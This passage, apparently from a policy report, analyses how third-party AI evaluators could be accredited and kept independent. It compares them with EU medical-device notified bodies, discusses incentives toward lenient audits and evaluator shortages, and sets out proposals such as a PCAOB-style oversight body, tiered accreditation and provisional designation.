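Only six companies signed the accord, so an AI evaluator would have few clients. An evaluator with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, and all of it if it loses its designation. If being strict would drive a client away, the evaluator is financially better off being strict only when leniency would raise its chance of losing its designation by more than 25 percentage points. For a notified body with 1,000 equal clients, the threshold is 0.1 points. The MDR's main protection against leniency, the threat of losing designation, would therefore be much weaker for AI evaluators, and it would matter much more to separate their income from the developers' choices.

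A small market is also easier to supervise. If five evaluators each carried out two major audits a year, officials could attend all ten. They could hardly attend every audit of thousands of medical device factories.

#### Too few evaluators

Europe's new rules for notified bodies contributed to a shortage of them, which left manufacturers waiting for certification. AI would start with a smaller pool of evaluators. Banning evaluators that use a developer's products at work could exclude most large consulting and auditing firms, and banning those that accept free access from developers could exclude METR. If an authority imposed both bans from the start, developers might have nobody left to hire. The EU's code of practice allows a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator to go without one.

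Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and calls the accord's approach a giant loophole. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter accreditation, but the question is still a good one. Brundage and colleagues would answer it with a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of American listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

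They also propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialities. This would ease the shortage, because a small group of biologists could test a model's knowledge of viruses without having to audit a data centre, and several small groups could work together on a full audit. The MDR already similarly limits each notified body to particular types of device.

An AI authority could almost immediately require evaluators to disclose their ties, report refusals and record which version they tested, at little cost. Strict financial independence should probably wait until a common fund exists to pay for it. The authority could also avoid some of the delays that followed the MDR by designating evaluators provisionally for a year or two and publishing what each still had to fix.
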